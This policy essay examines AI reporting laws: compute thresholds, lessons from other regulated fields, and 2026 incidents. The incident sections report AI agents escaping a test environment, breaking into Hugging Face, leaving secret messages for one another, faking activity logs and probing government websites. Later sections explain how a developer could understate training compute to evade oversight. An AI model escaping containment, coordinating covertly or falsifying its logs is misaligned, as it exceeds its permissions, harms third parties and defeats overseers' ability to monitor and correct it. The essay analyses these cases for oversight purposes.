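Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to match the purpose of the rule. Revenue suits a rule meant to spare companies that can't afford lawyers, but it is a poor sign of danger. A developer that has raised $5 billion but has no product or revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and would escape the fines and extra duties that California and New York impose on large frontier developers. It may also have more reason than its rivals to keep its work secret. Bommasani and colleagues share the trade groups' worry that a test of company size would miss small developers such as DeepSeek, and add that it can include big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

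A threshold on research spending would cover a developer with no sales. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate companies that build the most advanced AI, rather than individual models, with a company's yearly spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Regulating companies suits duties that concern a whole company, such as guarding weights or protecting whistleblowers, and makes it less important to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A spending threshold needs accounting rules, because a car maker and an AI laboratory may mean different things by "AI research". It can also miss efficient developers, though Magic must have spent far more on finding its method than the $4 million that one run cost.

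The cost of a single run is a narrower measure. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As chips become cheaper, the same sum buys more compute, so a fixed dollar threshold allows larger training runs over time. That limits the number of models covered, but it also exempts increasingly capable ones.

Tests of ability come closest to measuring the danger. Legislators worried about cyberattacks can ask whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, however much compute its training used. But the results exist only after training, too late to trigger advance notice, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. Tests are better suited to duties that apply before a release. The number of users is known even later and does not reflect the danger from a stolen model that its owner never released. It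 is better suited to rules on harms that come from wide use, and the Commission may consider it, along with test results, when designating a model below the compute threshold.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for comparing developers. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss reflects efficiency as well as compute, a threshold based on it would go out of date more slowly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely on reinforcement learning instead. Another problem for a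 legal duty is that every developer would have to measure loss on the same text, and OpenAI measured its own on private company code.

### Who can change a threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year.

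California and New York wrote the 10^26 threshold into statute, so only their legislatures can change it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the New York office's power to add reporting requirements doesn't obviously let it redefine which models count. A legislature might easily take 18 months to amend the threshold. At the rates above, the largest runs would grow elevenfold in that time, and the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall by three quarters.

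### Light duties and heavy duties

A common compromise is to accept a crude trigger for light duties but not for heavy ones. One argument for this is that the trigger's mistakes matter more as the duty gets heavier. Suppose a threshold covers 30 models, only six of which are dangerous enough to need attention, and misses two dangerous models below it. If the duty is a form that costs $10,000 a model, the 24 unnecessary forms cost $240,000. If it is outside testing that costs $10 million a model, the unnecessary tests cost $240 million. Missing the two dangerous models also matters more when the duty is testing, because tests would probably have done more than a form to reveal their faults.

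Even a light registration duty can do harm if its trigger is poor and officials treat the register as a list of everyone worth watching. They may then pay too little attention to a company like Magic.

Incident reporting is different because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company has to report only when something happens. Covering too many developers therefore adds little burden, and covering too few is the more serious mistake. If a model trained with 10^24 operations carried out a major cyberattack without human oversight, the state laws would not require its developer to report the attack unless the developer had also trained a larger model. Legislators could extend incident reporting to models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations without burdening many companies.

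A crude trigger can also support heavy duties if officials can correct its mistakes. The EU attaches much heavier duties than California to a threshold ten times lower, but it lets providers rebut a model's classification and lets the Commission designate models the threshold misses. Illinois requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers regardless of what their models can do. The European design is better on this point, provided that the Commission decides rebuttals and designations quickly.

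### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful data would be total training compute and results from tests for dangerous abilities for the same models, including many below the thresholds. Suppose officials tested 100 models and found ten with a dangerous ability. A threshold that flagged nine of those ten and only 15 of the other models would be a good filter. If it flagged five of the ten and 40 of the others, it would do little better than chance. The published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP are not enough to tell these cases apart.

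To find out how quickly compute thresholds become outdated, researchers need the training compute and loss of successive models from several developers, with loss measured on the same text. They could then separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Tadepalli says that existing estimates of efficiency gains differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on leading models. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities could pay for experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much performance drops, since most researchers can't afford to run them.

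Incident reports will be of limited help in judging the compute threshold, because under the state laws officials collect them only from frontier developers. Even if every reported incident involved a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that would not show that smaller models are safe. Officials would also need comparable reports from at least a sample of developers below the threshold.

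## What reporting duties have achieved in other regulated fields

It is too early to tell from the state AI laws whether developers' reports will prevent harm, even if a well-chosen threshold puts the duty on the right developers. Factories, mines, retailers, medical researchers and banks have had to report on themselves for much longer, and economists have measured some of the results. The findings conflict, partly because reporting can prevent harm in several ways and each study tests only one or two of them.

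### Warnings that let someone act

When thieves steal a company's customer records, a prompt warning lets customers cancel cards or freeze their credit before anyone misuses the data. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws requiring companies to give such warnings. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet.

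Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, analysed identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states, they found that disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The main weakness is the data, because many victims never complain and, in one survey the paper cites, more than half didn't know how the thief had got their details.

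Later studies disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of data. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that the laws differ too much to judge as a group. For each type of provision, Kesari compared the states that adopted it with a weighted average of states without it that had closely tracked them before adoption, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

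| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Company must notify affected customers (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| It must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| It must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| It must notify by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| The law covers encrypted data stolen along with its key | −11.5% |
| Company must notify even if it judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

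An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches. Both studies found that notifying regulators and credit agencies helps, so that is the safest result to rely on. A plausible reason is that credit agencies know how to act on a warning, whereas only 9 to 30 per cent of consumers sign up for protection when a company offers it.

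This supports sending AI incident reports to a specialised office. But people who receive a breach notice can protect themselves easily and effectively, because a bank can cancel a stolen card in minutes. Nobody can disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, so a warning about the theft is less useful unless officials can find the thieves or prepare the likely targets.

### How a duty produces too many reports

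Surprisingly, the stricter duty in the last row of the table was associated with more identity theft. Kesari's explanation is that a company claiming the low-risk exception usually has to investigate the breach first, and the investigation may improve its security. A company that must notify its customers whatever it finds has less reason to investigate carefully. If so, removing the exception ended self-assessments that had prevented harm. Customers may also stop reading notices when they get too many, as the legal scholar Fred Cate has warned.

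Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and authorities can fine them for missing one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models the effect of setting that fine too high. In his model, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

A simplified example shows the mechanism. Suppose a bank always pays the fine for a laundering transaction it didn't report. It will then report a transaction whenever

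(chance that it is laundering) × (fine) > (cost of reporting).

Suppose a report costs $100. In a year, a bank handles 100 transactions with a 50 per cent chance of being money laundering, 10,000 with a 1 per cent chance, and a million with a 0.01 per cent chance. Investigators have time to read 1,000 reports, and all the reports look alike.

| Fine | Bank reports if the chance is above | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Real cases investigators find |
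|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 10,100 | 150 | 15 |
| $2 million | 0.005% | 1,010,100 | 250 | Fewer than 1 |

When the fine is raised, the bank reports more real cases, but investigators read fewer of them. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. Ranking the reports would also help. If the bank put its most suspicious transactions first, investigators who read the top 1,000 would find 59 real cases at either of the higher fines.

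The state AI laws give a large developer a similar incentive, because failing to report an incident can cost it $1 million, while filing an unnecessary report carries little risk. But there are far fewer developers than banks, and the legal definition of an incident is narrow. If ten developers each filed a doubtful report every week, officials would receive 520 a year, or about two per working day. A small expert office could read those, but not the 52,000 a year that a thousand smaller companies would file at the same rate. This is a reason for caution about extending incident reporting far below the current threshold. Any extension should at least require developers to grade how serious they think each incident is.

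### Disclosure that changes what companies do

Publication is supposed to make companies behave better because they fear how others will react. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been copying customers' card details at Home Depot, the largest American home improvement retailer. They had taken 56 million card numbers over several months.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for a drop in sales at 302 of the company's stores over 20 weeks. It compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that did not, since angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales relative to the others, and concluded that breach laws may achieve little through customers switching to a competitor.

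The sales estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes a fall of about 16 per cent. The estimate for store visits is tighter and rules out a relative fall of more than about 5 per cent. Home Depot also seems to have learned of the theft from Krebs, so a duty to report it promptly couldn't have produced an earlier warning. The same limit applies to AI developers, because their reporting deadlines start only when they notice a problem.

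Customers who keep shopping at a store where thieves have just copied their cards are unlikely to leave an AI developer over a weak paragraph in its safety framework. Investors may be a better audience for these disclosures.

#### Mine safety

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank Act that required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include serious safety violations in their financial reports. The government already published these violations on a website, but few people visited it. The requirement therefore disclosed almost no new information and only put the facts where investors would see them.

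*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares 2,726 mines covered by the reporting duty with 23,533 others between 2002 and 2013. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the other mines from the change at the covered mines. Relative to the other mines, citations for violations per inspection hour fell by 11 per cent at covered mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The final article, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reports the same pattern.

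Christensen and colleagues doubt that companies with shareholders simply reacted more strongly to the disaster itself, because the two groups had followed similar trends for a decade and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. If inspectors had become reluctant to record serious violations because investors would read about them, they would probably have recorded more minor ones instead, and they didn't. The fall in injuries is harder to explain away, although mine operators report their own injuries and some may have become less candid.

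When inspectors issue an order over an imminent danger at a mine, the owner must file a special report within four business days. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent around these filings. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after these filings as when the order appeared only on the government's website.

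The safety improvement came with lower output per hour of work at covered coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. For an AI developer with revenue of $500 million, the same share would be $4.5 million a year, about 27 times the $166,500 implied by the Commerce Department's estimate of hours. Estimates that count only the time spent filling in forms therefore omit the cost of working more safely, which may be the largest cost of an effective reporting duty.

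This is the best evidence that disclosure alone can make companies safer, but the companies were disclosing facts that government inspectors had collected. Inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. No inspector visits an AI developer in California, so investors would be reacting to what the company says about itself.

#### Toxic releases

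American factories have had to report the chemicals they release since a 1986 law created a public record called the Toxics Release Inventory. More than 21,000 facilities now report to it. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study by Hamilton, which found that the companies concerned lost an average of 0.3 per cent of their stock market value in a day when the first figures came out. They also cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most.

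Companies reported much lower releases to the air under mandatory disclosure, but the large reductions they reported did not always appear in readings from the government's own air monitors. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the two in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* because the companies with the most to gain from cutting pollution also had the most to gain from underreporting it.

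They also examined the first digits of the reported quantities. In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Numbers that people guess or invent often don't follow it. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it, which suggests that plants were estimating those emissions badly or dishonestly.

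Neither check is conclusive. A monitor also picks up pollution from sources that don't have to report, and an odd pattern of digits isn't enough to work out the true quantity. There was also no comparison group of factories outside the programme, so nobody knows how much pollution would have fallen anyway. The checks show only that part of the reported improvement may not have been real.

Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. ProPublica journalists found figures on the Environmental Protection Agency's website that seemed to show dangerous emissions, but neither the public nor officials had responded. The figures were false. Apparently nobody had read them closely enough to raise the alarm or correct them.

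The EPA now checks selected reports every year, focusing on facilities with the largest releases, the largest changes since the previous year and the highest estimated risks. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but a plant that understates its releases by the same proportion every year could easily avoid attention. An AI office could check a developer's compute figure against data-centre records, but it would have no independent measurement, comparable to an air monitor's reading, for checking a claim that a model is safe.

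### Records made before the result is known

Medical researchers must register many clinical trials before they know the results. A trial measures many things, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and deaths, and registration fixes in advance which one is the main measure. A researcher who could choose afterwards could pick whichever one made the drug look good.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

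The comparison has no control group, and other things changed around 2000. Perhaps researchers had already made the easy discoveries in heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin could at least rule out stronger comparison treatments as the cause, since researchers tested about 60 per cent of the drugs against a placebo in both periods. Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials, which were registered, found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. Without registration, researchers might have presented those results as the main finding, and the success rate would have looked much as it did before.

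This case is the most informative about advance notice for AI. A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities also has many tests to choose from and can decide afterwards which ones count. If it had to record before training which tests it would run and what scores it would consider worrying, it would find a bad result harder to explain away. This would work even if officials had no power to stop the run. But the record would have to describe the tests, which neither New York's disclosure statement nor the European notice is required to do.

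#### Late and missing results

Registration also shows who has failed to report. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of completion. Regulators can fine them more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results are late.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors reported 41 per cent of them on time and 64 per cent in total. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31 per cent reported on time. DeVito and colleagues point to the apparent lack of enforcement. They checked whether results had been reported but not whether they were accurate, so actual compliance could be worse.

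Regulators have remained lenient. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to publish its warnings to sponsors but refused a petition asking it to impose fines. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about over 3,000 trials, according to Wicks and Clissold's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that results were missing for 29.6 per cent of the trials the agency had analysed. That is lower than the 36 per cent in 2019, but the FDA didn't say which period it had examined, so the figures may not be comparable. A spokesperson said that fines remained possible, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

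Even an unenforced duty seems to have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found 46 per cent had posted results on the register within five years. In a separate study of trials under a legal mandate, the figure was 77 per cent. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

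These results are fairly encouraging for AI. DeVito and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences, the sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. Large AI developers resemble the first group, since they have lawyers and file repeatedly. But outsiders could count the missing results only because the trial register lists every trial. New York's register lists companies, not models or training runs, so nobody could use it to calculate what share of model or training-run reports is missing.

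### What nobody declares

A public list of trials shows which results are missing, but checking declared activities does not reveal undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been visiting for years.

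In 1992 the agency's board also asked for earlier notice of new facilities. Countries had usually had to submit a facility's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The board asked them to submit it as soon as they decided to build. Inspectors would then have years to ask what the facility was for, and an undeclared building site would itself be a breach.

The equivalent for AI is notice of a new computing cluster, which Executive Order 14110 required and current state laws don't. A company may need a year or more to build a large cluster, but only days to train a model on it. Officials who knew where the clusters were would also have a way to detect an undeclared run. Iraq is only one case, though, and people remember it because declarations failed there. Nobody knows how many countries gave up a secret programme because they expected inspectors to find it.

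### How far the evidence carries over

Reporting worked best when the recipient had the time and power to act, the reports followed a standard form, someone outside the company checked the facts, and the company cared how its audience reacted. The state AI laws only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Where it was present | Where it was weak or missing | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
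| Recipient can act in time | Credit agencies told of breaches | Consumers who ignore notices | Officials get reports within days but can't halt a model |
| Standard form | Trial register | Breach laws that differ by state | Fixed items for incidents, but each developer designs its own framework |
| Outside checks | Mine inspections | Early toxic release reports | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
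| Audience matters to the company | Mine owners' investors | Home Depot's customers | The public sees frameworks but not incident reports |

Outside checks look like the most serious omission. Inspectors wrote the published records of mine violations, so owners couldn't improve their records by describing a violation more favorably. Bommasani and colleagues base their advice to "trust but verify" partly on similar experience with consumer products and energy.

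The small number of developers makes it easier to read their reports but much harder to find out whether reporting works. Christensen and colleagues had more than 26,000 mines to compare. There are perhaps a dozen large frontier developers, and almost all of them will come under New York's law on the same day, leaving no similar group outside it for comparison.

Rare disasters are harder still to study. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a reporting duty halves that chance. The chance of avoiding one for a century would be 37 per cent (0.99^100) without the duty and 61 per cent (0.995^100) with it. Even a century without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the duty had worked. A study of five or ten years would show almost nothing, however well designed it was.

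A reporting duty that reduces common accidents may not reduce rare ones by the same proportion. Better habits can prevent many injuries in a mine, but one unreported fault can still cause an explosion.

Officials can measure the earlier steps, however. They could send New York's office a realistic but fictional incident report, without warning its staff, and time how long it takes someone who understands the problem to call the developer back. If nobody called for three weeks, officials would know, before any disaster happened, that the duty was unlikely to prevent a fast-moving one.

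## What reports on AI training and incidents have shown so far

California's Office of Emergency Services has been responsible for receiving incident reports from AI developers since January 2026. The public doesn't know whether it has received any, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from documents that companies publish, a watchdog group's reading of them, and a legislative hearing.

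| Record | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department survey, 2024 | That the department sent it | Companies' answers |
| Frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53 | The documents | Redacted passages |
| Incident reports to California | An anonymised summary from 2027 | Each report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Each summary |
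| Notices to the European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk | The notices |

The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers to the Commerce Department's survey secret, so outsiders can't tell how many companies replied or how accurate the answers were. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the 2023 executive order showed that compute reporting was workable for officials and cloud companies, although nobody tested it against a company that wanted to mislead. The claim about cloud companies is too strong, because the order only told the department to propose a rule for them.

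There is almost as little evidence from California. By the end of September 2026, a large developer on the standard schedule would have reached three deadlines for summarising its assessments of internal use, but no public figure shows how many summaries, if any, the office received. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to triage information about incidents among the choices California faced in implementing the law.

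The annual summary to the governor and the legislature may not clear this up. The statute, as Counsel Stack prints it, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

There is no public sign that the European Commission has used the enforcement powers it gained in August 2026 to fine a company or restrict a model. Comparing the list of models with systemic risk with independent counts, such as Epoch AI's, would help outsiders check compliance. A model might be missing from the list because the company never notified the Commission, but it might also have received an exemption or never gone on sale in the EU.

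European incident reports should be more informative than American ones. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign the Code of Practice must analyse the root cause of an incident, describe the chain of events and list the corrective steps they took. They must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports go to the AI Office, so the public can't judge how good they are.

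### The Midas Project's complaints

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The watchdog said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the special safeguards the framework called for at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

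OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that it needed the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said it had not found such autonomy in its tests, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

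OpenAI deserves a little credit for explaining its reading of the clause in the safety report released with the model. But a framework binds a company only loosely if the company can clarify a promise just when it would have to keep it. Before OpenAI had a model to release, an auditor could have asked its staff how they understood the clause.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times during 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no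 tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explains how its practices align with regulation. The Midas Project objected that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

This complaint looks stronger than the one in February because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never made the assessments or made them and left out the results, but the attorney general could find out by asking for them.

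After the February complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public sign of a fine over either complaint. At the maximum rate, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million. But the complaints show that requiring developers to publish information lets outsiders find possible breaches without help from officials. The Midas Project could not have made a similar complaint about the quarterly summaries, which only officials see.

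### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the legal definition of a critical safety incident and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

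Three of the four events in the definition require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The other is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, though nothing public in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. It was also arguable that the breach fell outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

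California's officials reached a similar conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation with new evidence. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything public in July, so the argument that the breach did not have to be reported now rests mainly on the requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

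Arnold and Llerena object that this requirement is circular. A company has to report an incident only if it shows increased risk, but officials often need the report to judge whether it does. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even where nobody is hurt. The Office of Emergency Services replied to critics that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for minor breaches, since reports of them could distract officials from serious ones, but much less reasonable when a model escapes a test and attacks another company.

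Even a compulsory report would have needed only a date and a brief explanation. OpenAI would not have had to state how quickly it noticed the breach or whether it had seen similar incidents before. The outside investigation was far more detailed, but OpenAI limited it to 18 days in June and July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

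The episode also does not show that voluntary disclosure is reliable. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. An incident in May is a better test. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website, and this became public only in September, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. From 2027, victims will be able to report incidents directly to New York's office, but state law requires the office to review only developers' reports.

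The breach may still lead to enforcement, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into it.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

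On the public facts, OpenAI probably didn't have to tell California that the research model had reached the internet. There is no sign that anyone stole or tampered with the model's weights, that a catastrophic risk caused harm or that anybody was hurt, which rules out the three kinds of reportable incident that require harm. Of these, loss of control comes closest, since a developer whose model reaches the internet without permission has arguably lost some control of it.

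That leaves deception, but no public evidence establishes that the model deceived OpenAI or that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No report is known to exist, but one may have been filed, since it would be confidential.

If OpenAI did owe a report and discovered the incident on 20 September, California's deadline would have been 5 October, four days after the pause ended. The company could therefore have resumed training before telling the state why it had stopped. New York's law was not yet in force, but its deadline would have been 23 September, during the pause.

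OpenAI may also have told California about the incident in a quarterly summary, if it had assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

### Checking a declared training run

Training compute is easier to check than deception because it leaves traces in invoices, electricity use and hardware records. Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking a declared run, where officials start with a known company, model and compute figure, and finding an undeclared run, where they have none of these. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of doing either.

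The easiest way to check a declared run is to compare estimates of the compute it used. European officials can ask the developer for one estimate based on the chips and another based on the model, then make their own from the electricity used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is weak evidence of misreporting.

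This leaves considerable room for cheating. Suppose a company used 5 × 10^25 operations but gave one of its two estimates as 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. Even if the other estimate were accurate, the two would differ by a factor of only 5.6, and if the company falsified both consistently, they would not differ.

Electricity gives officials a figure that the developer may not control. In the illustrative run, assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The 50,000 chips would then draw 70 megawatts and use about 195 million kilowatt-hours in 116 days. An official with only the meter reading could work backwards:

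195 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 chip-hours.

That comes to about 2 × 10^26 operations if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second. A company that had declared 9 × 10^25 would have to explain why its data centre used more than twice the expected electricity. It could answer that the chips had spent the rest of the time serving customers, and nobody could disprove this from the meter readings. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often people relying on such readings would mistake other work for AI training.

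Cloud companies' billing records are more specific, showing which chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. Ansari rates this check as usable now, but it doesn't cover developers that own their data centres, and it is less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies.

European officials also face the problem that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to prove that their declared figures are right. Honest developers would have good reason to do this if officials were more sceptical of figures without such proof.

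California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so officials there have no declared figure to check. They could use the same methods to establish whether a company has passed 10^26 operations and is subject to the law.

### Finding an undeclared run

Officials looking for an undeclared run first need to know who could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Officials could also map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Few clusters are big enough for such runs, so the map would be manageable, but it would show only who was able to carry out a run.

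Software can help find AI training runs by sorting the jobs on a cloud company's machines into training and other work. Ansari cites software that identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time in cooperative conditions. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. A customer who disguised a training run might escape detection.

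Officials could also detect an undeclared run after the model is released by estimating its training compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI does. More efficient training makes this method less reliable.

Meters built into chips would in principle help with both tasks. But Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the chips to become widespread, so officials couldn't rely on them before about 2032. Until then, employees may be the best source of information about undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues recommend letting staff at developers and cloud companies report breaches anonymously.

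### Whether any report has changed a decision

No report required by these laws is publicly known to have changed a decision by a developer or an official. Several decisions in 2026 followed new information about AI risks, but that information came from companies' own tests, voluntary disclosures and the press.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, links that request to the Hugging Face breach, which state officials thought OpenAI didn't have to report.

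LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Governor Gavin Newsom's September order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents. The state's November recommendations included wider incident reporting and independent checks. The announcement of those recommendations, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to widen the reporting duty. Her office said it was unclear whether companies had been required to report any of the past year's incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

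Information about incidents can therefore influence both companies and legislators, but in these cases it did so because it was public. Confidential reports may have changed other decisions without outsiders noticing.

California could largely settle the point by publishing three figures in its annual summaries: how many incident reports the office received, how long it took to contact each developer, and how often the developer or another agency then did something it had not already planned. These totals would reveal no trade secrets. To determine the third figure, officials could ask the developer at the start of their first call what it intended to do, then compare the answer with what it did.

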